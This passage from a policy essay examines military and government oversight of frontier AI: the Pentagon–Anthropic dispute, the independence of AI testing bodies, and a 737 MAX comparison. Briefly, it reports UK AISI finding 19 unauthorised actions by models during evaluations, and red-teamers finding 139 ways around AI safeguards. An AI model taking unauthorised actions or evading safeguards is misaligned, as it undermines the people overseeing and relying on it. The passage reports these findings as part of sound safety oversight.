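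The appeals court's ruling also makes OpenAI's position less secure. If training a model to refuse requests counts as manipulation, a filter that OpenAI can change at any time probably does too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. OpenAI may then be able to keep its safeguards only while the department tolerates them.

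### Who gains from the government's leverage

The best argument for oversight through contracts is that a military customer can refuse to install a model until it passes a test. Defence testers also have good reason to look hard for at least one kind of safety fault, because a model that misidentifies a target or fails during an attack can get their own soldiers killed.

Supporters also appeal to democracy. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military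 confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). This is a strong objection to letting Amodei decide which operations are acceptable, but it doesn't show that the department should check itself, since Congress and the courts are accountable institutions too.

Critics can answer that a customer cares most about harm to itself. An agency that wants to monitor people has little reason to report that a model is too good at monitoring. In this dispute, the department used its leverage to try to remove two safety limits. It had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026, though it had worked with the company for years. The two rulings disagree about the department's motive, and neither cites a failed test of Claude Gov. The department's risk assessment seems to have followed the negotiation rather than new technical evidence.

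Buying a model also gave the government fairly little leverage. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and by November 2026 investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion. The designation put far more revenue at risk, because contractors might also drop Claude. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the government's measures took effect, but it kept its two limits. The threat depended on the government's public powers, since an ordinary customer can't tell other companies whom to buy from. Judge Lin found the broadest uses of those powers illegal.

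The department also had trouble doing without Claude. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Critics can reasonably ask why it would rely on a supplier it suspected of sabotage in wartime. The department could reply that its order allowed about six months to switch suppliers, and that removing a working system mid-war would itself have been dangerous. That reply is sensible, but it also shows that dependence on a model can outweigh an official finding that the model is a risk.

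### Officials with more than one job

Michael is the clearest case of overlapping roles. He is the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment against it, and he is also the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force in charge of designing the process for reporting incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Anthropic may therefore have to report its worst failures through a system designed by Michael, the official who calls it a supply-chain risk. The opposite concern applies to OpenAI, which officials may be reluctant to press because they need its models. No public evidence shows that Michael has misused a report or favoured a supplier, and it isn't clear that he would see individual reports. But companies will still consider who might read a report when they decide how much to disclose.

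The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, has a less visible conflict. It has roles under Order 14409 and in incident reporting, but it is also a customer. Judge Lin cited news reports from around April that the NSA had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model, a few weeks after the department declared the company a risk.

Defenders of these overlaps can say that few officials understand frontier models, and that those who use them learn things an outside inspector would miss. The Pentagon has dealt with this problem before by separating testers from buyers. In 1983 Congress created an office for operational testing, partly because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own new weapons. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, and a major weapons programme generally can't go into full production until the office has reported on it. A subscription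 to an AI model probably wouldn't count as one, though Congress could extend the rule. The office is still vulnerable to the department it checks, and in 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

### What safety laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company carries out the work. The main reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

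The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act still covers the hospitals' use. The Act also applies if the police later adopt a system built for the army, unless they use it for national security. The exemption also refers to AI systems, whereas the Act's duties on frontier developers concern general-purpose models. A developer that offers a model on the European market must therefore assess the model's systemic risks, even if an army also uses it. A version that only armed forces receive is harder to classify and might fall outside the Act. In either case, the AI Office couldn't use the Act to inspect how a defence ministry uses a model.

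Other rules have similar gaps. California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers don't have to cover that activity in their safety frameworks. The White House's 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI exempt national-security systems. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is meant to protect human rights, does not apply to national defence.

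The remaining oversight is mostly military self-regulation under the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon's lawyers review new weapons, and its 2023 directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who approve development. National-security agencies judge for themselves whether their AI meets the requirements of NSPM-11. The British Ministry of Defence has also written its own rules on dependable AI.

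Congress is the strongest outside check. It can withhold funding, question officials in closed sessions and change the law. If it banned agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, for example, "any lawful use" would no longer include that practice. That would give Anthropic much of the protection it wanted on surveillance, and elected legislators would set the limit, as the department's supporters prefer.

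### Evidence that would settle it

No public record shows that a safety finding changed a military deployment of a frontier model, or that officials ignored such a finding. The Anthropic dispute did change a deployment, but the dispute was over contract terms. A useful record would list each serious finding about a model that the armed forces used or wanted to use. It would include who made the finding, whether officials delayed, restricted or withdrew the model, and whether they had another model that could do the work.

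Suppose testers made 16 serious findings, half about models that the department could easily replace and half about models that it couldn't. If officials acted on six of the eight findings about replaceable models but only two of the eight about irreplaceable ones, the department's dependence on those models would seem to have affected their decisions. The difference might still be reasonable, because withdrawing an irreplaceable model can lead to deaths. A reviewer with the same secret information but no part in buying or using the models could reassess the findings about irreplaceable models. If the reviewer would have restricted the model in five of those eight cases, the department was probably too lenient.

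The removal of Claude is a more immediate test. The department evaluates each new model before using it, so it should have comparable results for Claude and its replacements. If the replacements did as well, the department gave up little safety to get broader permissions. If they made more dangerous mistakes and the department switched anyway, critics would have their strongest evidence so far. An inspector general could publish the comparison without describing any military operations.

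Supporters of oversight through contracts need a different kind of example, one in which the department refused to accept a model until its developer fixed a dangerous flaw, and preferably one in which civilian users also got the fix.

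## Independence: whether close working relations distort a safety body's judgement

CAISI and UK AISI do not buy the models they test, so they avoid the conflict of interest the Pentagon faces when it judges models it also uses. They still have reasons to be lenient, because a developer can stop giving them access to its models, and a government can cut their budgets, replace their directors or keep their reports from the public.

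Pressure from developers can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Political interference is pressure from the government of the day. The two need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, if Congress gave CAISI enough money to hire anyone it wanted, that could help protect it from capture, but whoever controlled the money would have more leverage over it.

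| What a safety body needs | Who can withhold it | What would make it more secure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The developer | A legal right to test them |
| Skilled staff | Developers, which pay more | Better pay and special hiring powers |
| Information about training and incidents | The developer | Reporting duties that someone checks |
| A budget | The legislature and the government | Funding fixed for several years |
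| A director who can deliver bad news | The president or minister who appoints the director | A fixed term with protection from dismissal |
| Permission to publish | Ministers or the White House | A legal duty to publish |

### Signs of dependence on developers

Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, criticised the American centre's role as industry's "primary point of contact". The centre's predecessor was supposed to work with universities and civil society as well as industry. Even under that body, she writes, NIST turned a planned working group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

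The centre also has support in the industry. OpenAI talked to administration officials in 2026 about preserving the centre's power, according to a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A company that lobbies for its own examiner may expect gentle treatment, or it may simply prefer scientists it knows to security agencies that could delay its products.

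No public evidence shows that the centre softened a finding to please a developer, but it has published little that would let anyone check. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions two model assessments, both of Chinese models that the centre could download without asking anyone.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. Both bodies rely on the same companies for access, so dependence on developers can't easily explain the difference. Funding and staffing probably explain more of it.

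### How CAISSI lost two directors and stopped publishing

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, and the White House removed him four days later. The Wall Street Journal's sources said some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. It is reasonable to worry about a tester who has just left a company he will examine, but the administration could have addressed that concern by keeping Burns away from Anthropic's models.

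His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who oversees the centre's parent institute, took over temporarily. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts a third departure, but other accounts describe only the two in 2026.

The centre's budget has not grown with its work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the centre's budget, but the £66 million that Brundage and colleagues reported fits the Associated Press's ratio better.

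The centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June but kept testing. According to the Wall Street Journal, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing while agencies implemented Order 14409, which Trump had signed the week before. Officials also had it take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing reports, although the White House said it had finished the order's testing framework by the start of August. A delay of a few weeks while agencies settled their roles would have been reasonable, but nobody in the administration has publicly explained why the halt continued. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross wanted more control over evaluations, though they may have been on the losing side of that dispute.

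The halt applies only to the centre's model assessments. CAISSI still helped write the federal practices on AI incidents in October. NDTV gives no dates for the Chinese assessments, so they may have come out before June.

In July the public learned from Anthropic that the centre's researchers had praised the company's new safeguards. Anthropic had an incentive to quote the praise, and the centre had no report of its own in which to add reservations. By stopping publication, the government also made the centre more dependent on developers to describe its work.

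Officials can suppress a report without a formal order. In a NIST-supported exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the results. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people who knew about the report said NIST held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well.

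Publishing evaluations selectively might be worse than publishing nothing, because readers with no reports know they are uninformed, while readers of a selection can be misled. Suppose a safety body does 40 evaluations and 10 find a serious problem. If officials release all 30 favourable reports but only four of the others, readers see problems in 12% of the published evaluations, when the true figure is 25%.

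### What the White House offers in return

On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

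The planned move is probably the same change that the Associated Press described in November as an informal reporting line to a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal one because there may be no written record of who can alter a finding.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the argument about influence, since an independent safety body may do little good if nobody in power listens to it. Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and he reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer says the tests had little effect on the decision.

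A White House official similarly told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made. That is a sensible reason to include testers in the meeting, but including them doesn't require anyone there to control what they publish.

### Sixty pages that officials withheld

The August framework raises the same problem, because outsiders can't read its rules and so can't tell whether officials treat companies equally under them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September.

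Allen, who writes for Protect Democracy, argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress. He also says the process has no legal authority at all. That goes too far, because Order 14409 told agencies to design the framework. However, an order can't give the president powers beyond those granted by Congress or the Constitution.

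The White House replied that national-security tests may involve classified information. A spokesperson added that officials would not necessarily share even unclassified details with everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's list, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises, covers 60 pages:

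- The seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and advice to the president.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government identifies as the record about its legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI laboratories, totalling 46 pages, that name "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The government says they draw on confidential customer lists.

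The case for secrecy is strongest for the customer lists and any test details in the framework. It is weaker for the framework's general rules, because White House staff had already gone through the finished text with the companies that officials would review. A judge could order the release of part of a document, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of early November.

The messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules. Although companies submitted the lists, Sam Altman's complaint about the government picking customers seems fair.

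### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has continued to publish results, including the weaknesses of its own cyber test in December 2026. Its account of the 19 unauthorised actions during its July evaluations embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. When it first published results, in 2024, it withheld the names of the five models it had tested.

The American institute used to publish similar work. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so companies can tolerate the publication of test results under a voluntary agreement.

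UK AISI still chooses what to reveal. It said in 2024 that it would publish selected results and leave out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Ministers also won't keep the public updated on which models the institute has tested. Readers therefore can't tell how many unfavourable results it has kept private.

It isn't clear who approves each report, or whether a developer can ask for changes. UK AISI has no statute of its own and is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so ministers could presumably stop a report. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Formally, UK AISI is at least as close to the head of government as CAISI is.

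The British example suggests that a safety body can work near the centre of power and still publish. But this depends on ministers who want it to publish, or at least don't mind. A better test of UK AISI's independence would be whether it publishes a report that undermines government policy, such as one that finds a serious fault in a model ministers have just agreed to buy.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

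The FAA, which approves new aircraft designs, has too few engineers to check every part itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know about the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

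Official inquiries disagreed about how far delegation was to blame:

- A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. It also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who worked for the FAA.
- A committee that the transportation secretary appointed concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective. It recommended improving delegation rather than abandoning it.
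- The House transportation committee's Democratic majority reported in September 2020 that the employees had a conflict of interest and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure.
- The inspector general found in February 2021 that weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation processes had hindered its oversight.

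Boeing also admitted in January 2021, in a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about a change to MCAS. A more distant regulator might have believed them too, especially if it had relied on the company's documents. But a regulator that tested the software itself would have had a better chance of discovering the change.

An AI safety body could face similar pressures, since developers have more experts than it does and are often in a hurry to release a product. But the comparison is weak in other ways. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests, and developers' employees don't make findings on their behalf. Neither body can stop a model's release, whereas the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. A private auditor working inside an AI company is in a position closer to that of the Boeing employees.

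Crashes also made the FAA's mistakes public. But if a safety body wrongly clears an AI model and someone uses it to steal secrets, the public may never learn about the theft or the mistake.

Foreign regulators were a useful check on the FAA. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other authorities. The European regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. This is a good argument for having more than one government test AI models, and against the White House's reported request that companies keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished.

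### Remedies and their record

Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and bars managers from interfering with their work. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. Rules against pressure seem to reduce it, but not to remove it while the company still pays the examiner.

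CAISI's supporters mostly want it established in law. H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would do this and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he argued that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency.

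A statute would prevent a president from abolishing the centre by himself, but he might still be able to make deep cuts to its staff and budget. The Pentagon's operational testing office also has a basis in law, yet it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after a 2025 order, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Other counts put the staff cut closer to half, perhaps because they leave out contractors.

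A fixed term would have helped only if it had kept Burns in his job. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the law lets the president end it early. Trump fired the bureau's head in August 2025, hours after it published weak employment figures. Congress could limit dismissal to cases of misconduct, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It is uncertain whether the Court would accept one for a less powerful official, such as CAISI's director.

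Requirements to publish have a mixed record too. The law requires the Pentagon's testing office to put its annual reports online, but in 2026 the office restricted them to people with a Defense Department access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. That concern has some merit, but it is a better reason to remove particular details than to restrict years of reports that anyone could already have copied.

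The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can't regulate or fine anyone, is a more encouraging example. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974. In September 2019 it publicly criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions that Boeing had used and the FAA had accepted for the 737 MAX. It could do this because it didn't need the FAA's permission to publish. A similar law for CAISI could require it to publish each assessment within a set time and to send Congress anything it had to withhold.

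Such reports would help only if Congress could enforce its requests. In October 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The department could ignore her with few consequences while her party was in the minority. She is now in line to lead the committee, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, and should have more power to compel answers. She also wants stricter instructions on how agencies spend money, which could help protect CAISSI's budget.

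Limits on moving between companies and safety bodies are the hardest remedy to apply because so few people can do the work. Kratsios wants experts to come to the centre for "tours of duty", which implies that they will go back to industry. Federal law already bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but it lets them take a job at that company.

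Research on officials who later join private firms has mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission generally pursued cases more aggressively if they later joined firms that defended companies against it, probably because doing so demonstrated their skills. An AI tester who hopes to work for OpenAI could impress it either by finding serious flaws or by overlooking them. A one-year ban on joining a company whose model the tester had examined would reduce the temptation to overlook flaws, but the centre would have to pay well enough that people still applied.
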